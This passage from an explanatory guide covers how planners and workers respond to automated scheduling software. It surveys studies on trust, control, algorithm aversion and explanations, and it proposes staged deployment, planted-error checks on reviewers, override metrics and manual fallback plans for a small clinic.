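| Satisfaction | Enjoys working with it | Likes the hours he gets |
| Willingness to adopt | Would choose to use it next month | Would rather keep it than go back to the old way |
| Actual reliance | Leaves most of its choices alone | Makes plans around the roster |

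A questionnaire can cover the first three rows, but only behaviour shows reliance. Ben's behaviour is hard to interpret because he has to follow the schedule whatever he thinks of it. More reliance isn't always better for the planner, because a good planner accepts the solver's sound proposals and rejects its bad ones. A study therefore has to count how often the planner does each.

### Two experiments with opposite results

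In *Incorporating user control in automated interactive scheduling systems*, Pollack and colleagues (2010) tested something close to the MAESTRO developers' claim that users prefer a joint schedule to an automatic one. The researchers were interested in people such as case managers, who book patients' appointments in hospitals and clinics. Participants used a working prototype to solve a series of clinic scheduling problems with different numbers of patients to place. The prototype offered several styles of interaction, which gave the user different amounts of control.

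Keeping full control became less efficient as the number of patients grew, but participants still preferred it.

Four years later, an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) suggested the opposite. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2014) had 24 people assemble a Lego model in a laboratory laid out like a small factory. Each participant worked with a robot, which could only fetch kits of parts, and an experimenter, who could fetch and build. The team had to fetch and build eight kits using two shared fetching stations, and had ten minutes to finish each kit once someone had started to fetch it.

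Every participant worked under three arrangements, in varying order. In one, the participant assigned all the tasks. In another, the participant picked their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In the third, the robot assigned all the tasks. In all three, the robot chose the order of the tasks.

| Who assigned the tasks | Average time to make the schedule | Average assembly time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
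| The participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds | 897 seconds |
| Both | 108 seconds | 564 seconds | 672 seconds |
| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds | 550 seconds |

The teams took 347 seconds longer when the participant assigned everything than when the robot did. The first 285 of those extra seconds passed before anyone had fetched a kit, so most of the delay came from slow planning. The participants' plans were also somewhat worse, but that added only about a minute.

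In a study by Gombolay and colleagues, participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to like shared control best and no control least, but participants didn't rate shared control significantly above full automation on any question.

A few participants disagreed. One said there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers", and another liked choosing tasks because some were more fun, even if the team finished slightly later. Some suggested that the robot assign tasks but let people override it if they became overwhelmed or bored.

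### Why the results differ

Control took extra time in both experiments, yet the clinic participants wanted to keep it and the Lego builders were glad to lose it, so efficiency alone can't explain the difference.

The tools may explain part of the difference. Huh's participants had scheduling software, whereas the Lego builders who assigned all the tasks had a list of how long each teammate took for each job and a blank sheet of paper. They had one attempt and no practice, and one of them called planning for three teammates "a headache". People may want control over a schedule without having to do all the arithmetic, but the Lego experiment didn't offer that option.

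The jobs were also different. A case manager's work is largely making schedules, while the Lego builders had to make one before they could start building. They spent five minutes planning and the next ten working to the plan, and nobody asked them to defend it afterwards. The staff who planned the Mars rovers' days had to defend their plans to a committee, and although their software was good, they rarely let it build the whole plan.

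Huh and colleagues asked how people wanted to complete scheduling tasks, whereas the main question in the Lego experiment was whether people would want to work with the robot again. Someone could like a robot that plans well and still want more say over their own tasks.

A second Lego experiment tested whether the robot itself made a difference by replacing it with a person who had the same abilities and duties. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) describe both experiments in a longer paper of the same title. Participants valued the human teammate more overall, but giving a teammate the right to assign tasks raised their opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the human. People already expect a colleague to be able to plan, so a robot that can do it may have impressed them. The clinic's planner, who has used scheduling software for years, probably won't be as impressed.

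When the builders controlled their own tasks, they also took on 11% to 12% more work than the robot would have given them, but they showed no such tendency overall with a human teammate. Gombolay and colleagues noticed this only after the experiment and warn that it could wear off as the work becomes routine.

The differences in tools and in jobs seem the most convincing explanations because they also fit what happened on the Mars missions, but no experiment has varied the two separately. The Lego builders were students and young professionals, 27 years old on average, who spent 90 minutes in a laboratory. Gombolay and colleagues point out that the builders did not risk losing their livelihoods to a robot, and that factory workers who share a building with one for years may feel differently.

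### Liking the plan without knowing it

Ratings like these don't measure one drawback of handing over the planning. Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) used the same Lego task in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* to test how well people knew what their team was doing. They divided 20 people among the three arrangements and gave everyone three minutes to study the finished schedule. After about 200 seconds of work, an experimenter stopped the team and asked the participant what each member was doing, had done before and would do next.

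The researchers scored mistakes, so a lower number is better. On the team's current actions, people whose robot had done all the planning averaged 2.13, compared with 0.67 for those who had shared the planning. On everything the team had done so far, the first group averaged 7.88, compared with 3.38 for those who had assigned the tasks themselves. People who had planned for themselves were also more confident that they knew what was going on.

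Each group had only six to eight people, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. But their direction agrees with older research on automation, and the differences matter most when something goes wrong. If Ana goes home ill at ten, a planner who built the morning's schedule already knows that P2 can see nobody else, while one who liked the solver's schedule and approved it at a glance has to work that out as P2 waits.

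### After the software makes a mistake

Some people avoid software even when it does better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this behaviour in *Algorithm Aversion*, after studying people who chose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were especially likely to avoid it, even if they had watched it beat the human. The researchers found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after both make the same mistake.

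Suppose the clinic's solver gets 5 bookings in 100 wrong and the planner gets 10 wrong. If the planner gives up on the solver after its first bad booking, the clinic will have 5 more wrong bookings in every 100. The planner may never notice, because once the solver is off, nobody sees which bookings it would have made.

Overrides based on information that the solver lacks should not be called algorithm aversion. To identify aversion, a researcher has to know that the software would have done at least as well as the person who overrode it, which is much easier to establish for forecasts than for rosters.

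A small amount of control seems to make people more willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran three studies in which they paid people according to the accuracy of their forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes. People seemed to want some control over the result but to care much less about how much they had.

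Other research finds that people often like algorithms from the start. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than another person. The effect was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

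This could explain much of the difference between planners and scheduled workers. Logg and colleagues found less enthusiasm for algorithms among experienced professionals and among people whose alternative was their own judgement, and the planner fits both descriptions. Ben's alternative to the solver is the planner's judgement, so he may prefer the software for the same reason that people in the experiments preferred an algorithm's advice to a stranger's.

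### When making corrections lowers confidence

Letting users correct a system can also make them think less of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) showed 107 online workers 90 pictures in which a system had supposedly marked every human face. The system was fake, and the researchers had set its accuracy at 80% throughout. Some participants only said whether the faces in each picture were marked correctly. Others also had to fix the mistakes by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones.

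Those who fixed the mistakes were more likely to think the system had become worse. Telling people that the system was learning from them made no difference. All groups together also gave lower estimates of its accuracy after the third round than after the first. Honeycutt and colleagues think people remember a mistake better once they have spent time fixing it. They also conclude that such corrections reduce trust, but the evidence for that is weaker because trust ratings in this experiment didn't differ significantly between the groups.

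The researchers then repeated the design with a task that has no single right answer. A program sorted textbook passages into computer science and history and highlighted the words that had influenced it most. Some participants could change the highlights to the words they thought most relevant. This did not reduce their trust in the program or how accurate they thought it was. People in every group thought the program was improving, although it wasn't.

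Planners correct a schedule both to fix mistakes and to suit their preferences. Booking P4 while Ben is on leave is a mistake, like a box around something that isn't a face. If the solver fills Friday afternoon and the planner wants a lighter one, the correction expresses a preference. If the experiments carry over to scheduling, a planner who corrects leave dates every morning will come to think badly of the solver, even if its schedules are otherwise good. The clinic can avoid this by connecting the solver to the leave records, which leaves the planner to adjust for preferences.

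These findings are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, because Dietvorst's group recorded which forecasts people chose to use, while Honeycutt's group recorded what people thought of a system they had to use. A planner could easily think less of the solver after correcting it all week and still prefer it to making the schedule from scratch.

### What a slight change means in a schedule

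Moving one person in a schedule usually means moving someone else, whereas a user can raise one person's forecast by two points without lowering anyone else's. The small clinic's schedule has 35 valid alternatives, and only four of them move a single patient: P4 can go to Ben at 11, P5 to Ben at 11 or Ana at 12, and P6 to Ana at 12. The other 31 move at least two.

These four moves are the closest equivalent to slightly modifying a forecast. The clinic could let the planner make any of them freely and require a second opinion for any other change. If people mainly want some control, this might be enough for them to accept the solver.

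The forecasting studies can't settle this, because a patient may want one of the other 31 schedules. If P5 can only come at 10 and asks for Ben, none of the four free moves helps, and the planner's slight control feels like a refusal. Capping the number of moves also doesn't limit the harm. For example, moving P6 to Ana disturbs nobody else, but P6 gets on better with Ben.

If people accept scheduling software because they can change something small, an organisation could win their acceptance with a control that hardly affects the schedule. A planner's satisfaction would then be poor evidence that the planner has real control.

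### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, measured trust, liking and reliance separately among 24 nurses and doctors running a simulated labour ward. The participants assigned nurses to patients and patients to rooms, and could accept or reject occasional recommendations from a small robot or an ordinary computer. Each person played four ten-minute rounds, two with good advice and two with bad, without being told which was which.

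| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Average trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 188 of 208 (90%) | 26 of 204 (13%) | 4.22 |
| Computer | 176 of 203 (87%) | 21 of 214 (10%) | 4.16 |

Staff were good at judging the advice, and about equally good whether it came from the robot or the computer. They also trusted the two about equally, but they liked the robot more and rated it higher on questions such as whether it could be a friend. A clinic that asked staff only whether they liked its software could therefore learn very little about how they use it.

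Trust scores also varied less with the quality of the advice than acceptance did. Average trust was 3.22 for bad advice and 5.17 for good on a seven-point scale, while acceptance was 11% for bad advice and 89% for good.

Some of the bad advice was easy to spot because it was impossible to follow, such as putting a patient in an occupied room. When the software gave bad advice, it chose at random between impossible suggestions and ones that were possible but poor. If half were impossible and staff rejected all of those, they accepted about 22% of the possible but poor ones. A real solver enforces its hard constraints, so most of its bad proposals will be harder to spot.

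Participants also took time to adjust when the quality of the computer's advice changed. In the first round after the advice turned bad, they accepted 9 of 51 bad suggestions, while other participants accepted 3 of 55 in the next round. The numbers are small, but the same thing might happen at the clinic after a software update, when the planner still expects the quality of the old version.

### Advice in the user's own style

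The good advice on the labour ward came from a program that had learned from more than 3,000 decisions made by seven experienced nurses in the same simulation. The program therefore recommended roughly what a colleague would have done, which may be one reason staff accepted so much of its advice. Gombolay and colleagues note that a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that advice is good.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested the effect of style directly in *Strategic Conformance* (2016). They gave 16 air traffic controllers advice on keeping aircraft apart. Without telling them, the researchers took some of the advice from the controller's own earlier solutions and some from a colleague who had solved the same problem differently. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

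Both kinds of advice came from qualified controllers, so the preference had more to do with familiarity than with safety. A clinic's solver could therefore choose, among equally good schedules, the one most like the planner's usual work. If Ana normally sees P1 before P2, the solver could keep that order. But a solver that copies the planner's habits will also copy the planner's mistakes, which the planner will then be less likely to notice.

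### What explanations do

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad, as designers often hope. Participants worked on three kinds of task with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. They did better with the AI's help than without it, but explanations did not improve their performance further.

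Accepting advice indiscriminately can still save time if most of it is good. With the clinic's earlier figures, rejecting a bad proposal saves 40 minutes and rejecting a good one wastes 30. Suppose an explanation makes the planner equally more likely to accept either kind. The clinic then gains time on average if more than about 57% (40/70) of the solver's proposals are good. But the planner is no better at judging proposals, and the calculation changes completely if one bad proposal in a hundred could seriously hurt a patient.

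Explanations of a schedule might do better than those in the experiment if they give the planner something to check. For example, "P4 moves to 11 because P5 needs Ben at 10" names a patient and a reason, so a planner who knows that P4 starts work at 11 can see that the move will fail. An explanation like "This schedule makes the best use of staff time" only encourages agreement, because it gives no details to check. The idea is reasonable but needs testing with real planners and some deliberately bad schedules.

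### What workers want from a schedule

Scheduled workers usually see only the resulting schedule, so they judge the software by what it gives them. In the 2017 series of Lego experiments, Gombolay and colleagues asked 18 people whether they preferred to fetch kits or build them, and 14 chose building. The robot then followed their preference in one round, ignored it in another and did nearly the opposite in a third. The three schedules took about the same time. People most wanted to work with the robot that followed their preference, and least with the one that went against it.

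The researchers also found that people were usually willing to give up their preferred tasks if the team worked better as a result. Giving up 15 minutes of Lego is much easier than giving up a free Saturday, so workers on real rosters may be less willing.

People with more work of their own tended to rate the whole team more highly, although the schedules took about the same time. The correlations were weak, between 0.27 and 0.31. Still, Ben may look at his empty hour at 11 and conclude that the whole schedule is inefficient, when the hour is empty because the patients were divided evenly.

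When employers ask for preferences, workers also come to expect that those preferences will be considered. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people trusted a decision more if the team had considered their views, but less if the team had asked for their views and then ignored them. This may be why nurses who complain about HCA's software, Timpani, mention ignored leave requests in particular. A nurse can't tell from the roster alone whether the software rejected a request or never received it. A short reason, such as "three others had already asked for that day", would at least make that clear.

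### Fairness and the absent boss

Workers sometimes consider software fairer than a manager. Bai, Dai and colleagues studied this in an Alibaba warehouse for *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022). For 15 days, a machine gave a randomly chosen half of the workers their lists of items to collect, and a person gave the other half theirs. The machine and the person followed the same rule, so neither group received better lists.

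Workers who got their lists from the machine rated the process about one standard deviation fairer, a large difference. They also collected items roughly 16% to 18% faster. A second group of warehouse workers showed similar results.

A possible reason, given by one of the Lego builders, is that a robot removes the influence of "the ego of the team leader". Workers can't get an easy list by flattering a machine, and they don't suspect it of favouritism. This advantage depends on workers believing that the rule is neutral. The lists were also interchangeable, whereas a roster has to treat a single parent and a student differently to be fair to both.

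When a planner overrides the solver, the schedule can become more humane for one worker but seem less fair to another. Suppose the planner moves Ben's late appointment to Ana because Ben has a class that evening. Ben is grateful, but Ana sees that a person chose to give her the late hour, and she may resent it more than if the solver had done so. She has less cause for suspicion if the planner records the reason and the clinic applies it equally to everyone.

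### People who schedule themselves

Astronauts on long missions may have to be both planners and scheduled workers. The further they travel, the longer they wait for an answer from Earth, so NASA has been testing software called Playbook that lets crews plan their own days. Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski (2022), in *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, evaluated how much people trusted Playbook and how easy they found it to use. They warn that crews may misuse software that doesn't support the right degree of trust.

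NASA (2022) describes a remote experiment in which 31 people used Playbook to build or repair a timeline. Depending on the trial, a third or two thirds of the activities had constraints, such as an earliest start time. The researchers measured trust and usability separately from speed, workload and the quality of the result. In *Usability and Trust*, Marquez (2024) concludes from this line of work that highly usable software enables trust.

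That is plausible, but the relationship could also run the other way, since people who trust a program may be more forgiving of its awkward menus. Ease of use is also a poor reason to trust a schedule, because a solver with a well-designed screen can still have the wrong travel times. In *Multidimensional Usability Assessment in Spaceflight Analog Missions*, Shelat, Homer and colleagues used two questionnaires to assess what crews in simulated missions thought of such a tool. One gives a single score, while the other scores several aspects of the experience separately. The separate scores are more useful to a designer because they show whether people found the tool confusing or just dull.

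Records of behaviour can supplement these ratings. For a master's thesis, *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance*, Qasemzadeh (2026) logged what people did on a website where they registered for an exam by hand, with an AI's assistance, or with the AI carrying out the steps. The 160 participants include everyone who started the task. If more people gave up under one arrangement than another, comparing only those who finished would be misleading. Registering for an exam also doesn't affect anyone else's place on a roster, so the study provides little evidence about shifts.

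The evidence from simulated space missions is closer to real scheduling. Marquez (2024) presented preliminary results at a NASA research workshop from a crew in a sealed habitat on the ground. The crew regularly rescheduled its own activities throughout the mission, including on days when nobody had asked it to. The frequency seemed to depend on what was happening in the habitat. People who keep using a tool without being asked probably find it worth using, however they would rate it. But each crew member was moving their own work and did not have to persuade a patient, a colleague or a union that the new time was better.

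## Testing whether human control works before and after launch

A planner who likes the solver and accepts nearly all its schedules can still approve a bad one. The clinic therefore needs to give the solver authority in steps, and check at each step that people can still catch its mistakes and take over.

| Step | What the solver does | Evidence needed to go further | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
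| Silent run | Makes schedules that nobody uses | It breaks no hard constraints and its data are right | The manager, after a second planner compares the schedules |
| Recommendation | Proposes, and the planner decides | Planners catch planted flaws, and results are no worse than before | The manager and the planners |
| Reversible decisions | Books routine slots before any text goes out | Undo and the fallback both work in time, and complaints haven't risen | The head of the clinic |
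| Extension or withdrawal | Gains or loses one type of decision at a time | Limits that the clinic wrote down before launch | The head of the clinic extends; anyone on duty can withdraw |

Engineers use much the same order in other fields. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for software that controls safety-critical systems, with full use only after rollback and monitoring have been tested.

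### Running the solver silently

In a silent run, the solver works on live data while staff schedule as before, without seeing its output. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, show why a silent run is worth doing even after earlier tests went well. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On old data it scored 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In five months of silent use it scored 0.50, because it marked every kidney as obstructed.

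The new patients were younger and more often had the problem on the right side, but when the researchers adjusted for this, it barely helped. The main cause was the file format, because the model was trained on JPEG images and many of the new ones were PNG files. Saving them as JPEGs raised the score to 0.85, and after retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. A scheduler could fail because of a similar data problem, for example if the clinic's calendar exported cancelled appointments as booked ones.

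Laboratory tests miss some of these faults. In an experiment on software upgrades for robots, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found 60% of the detected faults in an isolated test environment. The other 40% appeared only when the upgrades ran silently under live conditions.

Silent runs have no standard length. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month run that covered 1,052 admissions. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that hospitals run these trials in very different ways and have no formal guidelines. The clinic's run should at least include a public holiday and a week when a therapist is ill.

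The period before launch is also the last chance to measure the old process. If nobody counts how often the planner's own schedules go wrong, or how many swaps staff request, the clinic will have nothing to compare the solver with later.

A silent run can't show how effects build up, because each day's silent schedule starts from where the existing process left off. Konstantelos, Wiebe and colleagues (2022) faced the same limit in *Fab-Wide Scheduling of Semiconductor Plants*, which tested their scheduler on 12-hour snapshots of a Seagate factory in Northern Ireland that makes hard disk parts. The scheduler shortened average production times, weighted towards urgent work, by about 1% compared with the best set of rules they tried. Each snapshot started afresh, so the comparison couldn't show gains or harms that take longer than 12 hours to appear.

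### Letting it recommend, then act

Microsoft used the recommendation step for software that decides where to put new racks of servers. Rack placement is more a problem of space and power than of time, but the handover worked as it would for a schedule. According to *Online Rack Placement in Large-Scale Data Centers* (2025), managers in 13 data centres could accept or reject each suggestion during a three-month pilot. The pilot soon exposed bad data, such as rooms that weren't available and rows that were already reserved.

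The developers then asked managers to give a reason for each rejection. The most common reason was that the model ignored the needs of particular engineering groups. Adding those needs to the model cut that reason's share of rejections from over 40% to under 20%. Managers accepted 35% of suggestions in April 2023 and over 60% in July.

Acceptance could also rise because managers had stopped checking the suggestions, so the researchers compared results. Over 11 months, the share of power capacity that the layout made unusable grew by 1.03 percentage points in data centres that followed more than 60% of suggestions, and by 3.02 points in the others. That is encouraging, but Microsoft didn't randomly assign sites to follow the software. The researchers adjusted for seven characteristics of the 49 data centres, but well-run sites might still both accept more suggestions and waste less power capacity.

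In the third step, the solver acts by itself on decisions that are easy to undo. Seagate's managers could also limit its authority by choosing which groups of machines it could influence and how strongly, starting with small nudges whose benefit was easy to check. The trials ran from March to May 2022, and by June the scheduler was running around the clock.

Before the trials, Seagate's specialists often had to write manual rules to hold work back from a bottleneck. In the final weeks they made fewer than 150 rule changes a week. Konstantelos and colleagues call this a decrease of over 300%. A count can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that the earlier number was several times higher. They take the drop as strong evidence that the factory needed less intervention. They may be right, but most of them work for the company that built the scheduler, and specialists would also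 write fewer rules if they had given up correcting it.

### Who can extend or withdraw authority

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a recruitment example in which staff handling individual applications can ignore the AI's assessment, while two other groups, who monitor the whole system, can stop it. At the clinic, the planner could reject any plan, and both the planner and the manager could switch the solver off. One person should be enough to stop it, because a mistaken stop means a morning of scheduling by hand, while a mistaken extension could do harm for months.

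In *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose giving each of these rights to people who have the relevant information and answer for the result. They derive this from theory, and the deployments they reviewed don't show how much it helps. They also argue that better performance alone doesn't justify more authority. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from interviews with 18 practitioners that an organisation should give AI only as much authority as its checks can support.

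Seagate has kept extending its scheduler's role. *Deployment of a Novel Production Planning and Prescriptive Analytics Solution* (Steele, Elaoud and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of autonomous decisions at every level, from supply planning to individual tools. There is much less evidence about withdrawing such systems. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, change and retire their models in practice. The clinic will therefore have to set its own limits for withdrawing the solver, and should do so before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend it.

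The solver should also go back a step after a major update. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evidence about an AI system should no longer count when a new model or tool could change the system's behaviour.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Decisions that people change or reject, divided by all decisions | A low rate has several possible causes |
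| Time before approval | Time from opening a plan to approving it | A plan left open over lunch looks like careful review |
| Share of plans edited | Plans with at least one human change, divided by all plans | A trivial edit counts as much as a rescue |
| Outcome of overrides | Results of overrides, compared with similar cases left to the solver at random | Without random choice, people override the hardest cases |
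| Planted errors caught | Flawed test plans that reviewers stop, divided by all they saw | Easy flaws flatter the reviewers |
| Time to regain control | Minutes from the alarm to a valid schedule that a person has checked | People respond faster in a drill they expect |
| Complaints and swap requests | Number per 100 shifts, compared with the old process | Workers stop asking if nobody answers |

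The override rate and the share of plans edited can differ widely. A planner who changes one booking in every 30-booking daily plan edits 100% of plans but overrides only 3.3% of decisions. Time spent editing is often a more useful measure than either. *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (2026) reports that log transport planners spent one to two hours a day correcting routes before they got a new system, which learns from all their edits, including bad ones.

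The outcomes of overrides show whether enough of them are right to pass the break-even point. Swap requests can reveal problems that planners miss. If staff asked for 6 swaps per 100 shifts before launch and 11 afterwards, the solver probably doesn't account for something that matters to them, even if the planners approved every roster.

### Why few overrides can mean three different things

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, concludes that someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes isn't reviewing its work. A low but nonzero override rate is ambiguous. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that close agreement with a model may reflect appropriate reliance or overreliance. A planner may also see a mistake and approve the plan anyway because the manager counts overrides.

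The clinic can tell these apart better if planners sometimes write down their own choice before they see the solver's.

| | Good solver | Inattention | Fear of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own choice | Usually matches the solver's | Hasty or missing | Often differs, but the planner approves anyway |
| Planted flaws | Catches most | Misses many | Notices them but may not reject the plan |
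| Time before approval | Longer for harder plans | A few seconds for everything | Often long |
| Complaints from workers | Few | More | More |

Real planners may show a mixture of these patterns. Asking each planner privately after each test, "Did anything look wrong?", would help separate people who missed a flaw from people who noticed it but kept quiet. The two groups need different help, because a lesson in spotting errors won't benefit someone who kept quiet for fear of blame.

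### Two sites with the same override rate

The most direct test is to plant errors and see what share of wrong proposals reviewers catch. In the version Hsu and colleagues describe, someone occasionally inserts a harmless but wrong proposal, and the software intercepts it before it can take effect.

Suppose a health company has two sites, and planners at each override 5% of the solver's plans. Over eight weeks, the planners at each site review 1,000 real plans and 40 planted ones with deliberate flaws, about one a day. They know that tests happen but not when. The flaws are ones that a real solver could produce, such as a patient booked before the morning's first bus arrives. The software blocks any planted plan that the planners approve and leaves all 40 out of the other statistics and the solver's training data.

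| | First site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| Real plans overridden | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Planted flaws caught | 36 of 40 (90%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| 95% interval for the catch rate | 77% to 96% | 40% to 69% |
| Estimated real flaws missed | 6 | 41 |

The interval is the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. It is wide because 40 plans is a small sample, and it would be wider if one or two planners reviewed most of them. Even so, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large between the sites.

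The last row assumes that every override fixed a real flaw and that real flaws are as easy to spot as planted ones. On that basis, the 50 overrides at the first site would be 90% of about 56 flawed plans, and the 50 at the second would be 55% of about 91. If the second site's catch rate is between 40% and 69%, it would be missing 22 to 75 flawed plans. The true number is lower if some overrides were unnecessary, and higher if real flaws are harder to spot. Either way, the second site's solver may be producing more flawed plans than the first's, even though the override rates are equal.

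The second site should immediately stop counting approval as a safeguard. Hsu and colleagues, like the EDPS, would judge a system by how people actually use it. The site can leave routine bookings to the solver, because mistakes in them are easy to fix. For decisions that are hard to reverse, it should go back to having the solver list options and the planner choose.

Then it should look at the 18 plans that got through. If most came late in the afternoon, the planners probably have too much to review. If most involved transport, the screen may not show bus times. If one planner approved most of them, that person may need training or may have been covering for two colleagues.

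*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies for reflexive approval. One is to have people judge a case before they see the recommendation. This makes sense because, in an experiment the book describes, people anchored on a risk score and their decisions became no more accurate. But a planner who has to build every schedule first gains nothing from the solver, so the site should ask for this only on one or two doubtful bookings a day. The book also suggests requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement. With 25 plans a day, planners would soon paste in the same sentence, so it would be better to require reasons for only a small sample of plans.

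After the changes, the site should repeat the test with 40 new flaws. Catching 34 would be convincing, but an improvement from 22 to 28 (70%) could easily be luck.

### Losing the skill to take over

A planner who passes the test this year may do worse next year. Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in automated industrial plants, where operators have to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Taking over requires skill, but skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies this point to people who check the output of language models.

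Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from watching to controlling, and may have to take over before they understand the situation. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day. At the clinic, this might be the morning when the solver crashes and Ben is ill. A planner who once knew by heart which patients could move may have forgotten after two years of relying on the solver, and a new planner may never have learned.

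More recent work supports the claim about attention better than the claim about skill. Hsu and colleagues cite experiments on complacency and studies of drivers who had to take over from automated cars, and conclude that people who supervise a competent system tend to become slow and disengaged. The Lego builders whose robot did all the planning also lost track of their team's work. Bosch and colleagues, whose interviewees included a developer of airline crew-planning software, treat maintaining staff skills as a separate item for organisations to track. None of this shows how fast a planner forgets how to make a schedule, so the clinic has to measure it.

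Practice without the solver is the most promising remedy because it uses the skill that planners may lose. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduled practice and regular tests of how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided. Once a month, the clinic's planner could draft the next day's schedule by hand, then have the solver check it before anyone publishes it. This takes a few hours, but patients don't get a worse schedule.

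Rotation means moving planners between reviewing the solver's plans and other work, such as phoning patients. It may keep them alert and remind them why appointments go wrong. But planners who rotate away from scheduling also practise it less, so rotation helps more with boredom than with lost skill. A clinic with one planner can't rotate anyone.

Planners should pay closer attention if they review fewer but harder bookings. A planner who checks 300 bookings in two hours has 24 seconds for each. If the solver flags 25 doubtful ones, the planner can spend four minutes on each and have 20 minutes left. However, the solver may fail to flag its own mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers.

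The planner should use the remaining 20 minutes to check five of the other bookings, chosen at random. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food assistance, supports this. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, while adding ordinary reviews brought 25. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but random checks at the clinic can also find errors that the AI never flags. If 2% of the unflagged bookings are bad, a planner who checks five a day has an 87% chance of finding at least one in 20 working days, after 100 checks.

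### A schedule for when the software fails

Liu and colleagues say that a fallback must produce an acceptable alternative, and that this alternative must be rechecked, before the deadline. Among the systems they reviewed, they found backup methods and human intervention more often than evidence of complete, timely recovery. One scheduler had a backup method that was never needed during its tests.

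Each evening, after a person has checked the next day's schedule, the clinic could save it and print it with the patients' phone numbers and requirements. The copy mustn't depend on the same server or login as the solver. If the solver has been working from bad data, last night's schedule may be wrong too, so the clinic should also keep the last version from before the fault.

During a failure, the planner should leave every appointment that still works unchanged. Suppose the small clinic's solver is down and Ben calls in sick. The saved schedule has P1, P2 and P5 with Ana at 9, 10 and 11, so they can stay. P6 can move to Ana at 12, but she would then work four hours without a break, so the planner should ask her before ringing P6. P3 needs Ben, and P4 can only come at 10 or 11, when Ana is busy, so the planner has to ring both and offer another day. New requests go on paper until the software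 is back. Someone has to enter the changes as pins before the solver runs again.

The clinic should rehearse this every few months, preferably without warning the planner. If the 9 o'clock patient leaves home at 8:30 and the software fails at 8, the planner has half an hour to notice, find the printout, check who is in and make the calls. If a rehearsal takes 50 minutes, the clinic needs a simpler fallback or an earlier alarm, and the solver shouldn't get more authority until the clinic has one.
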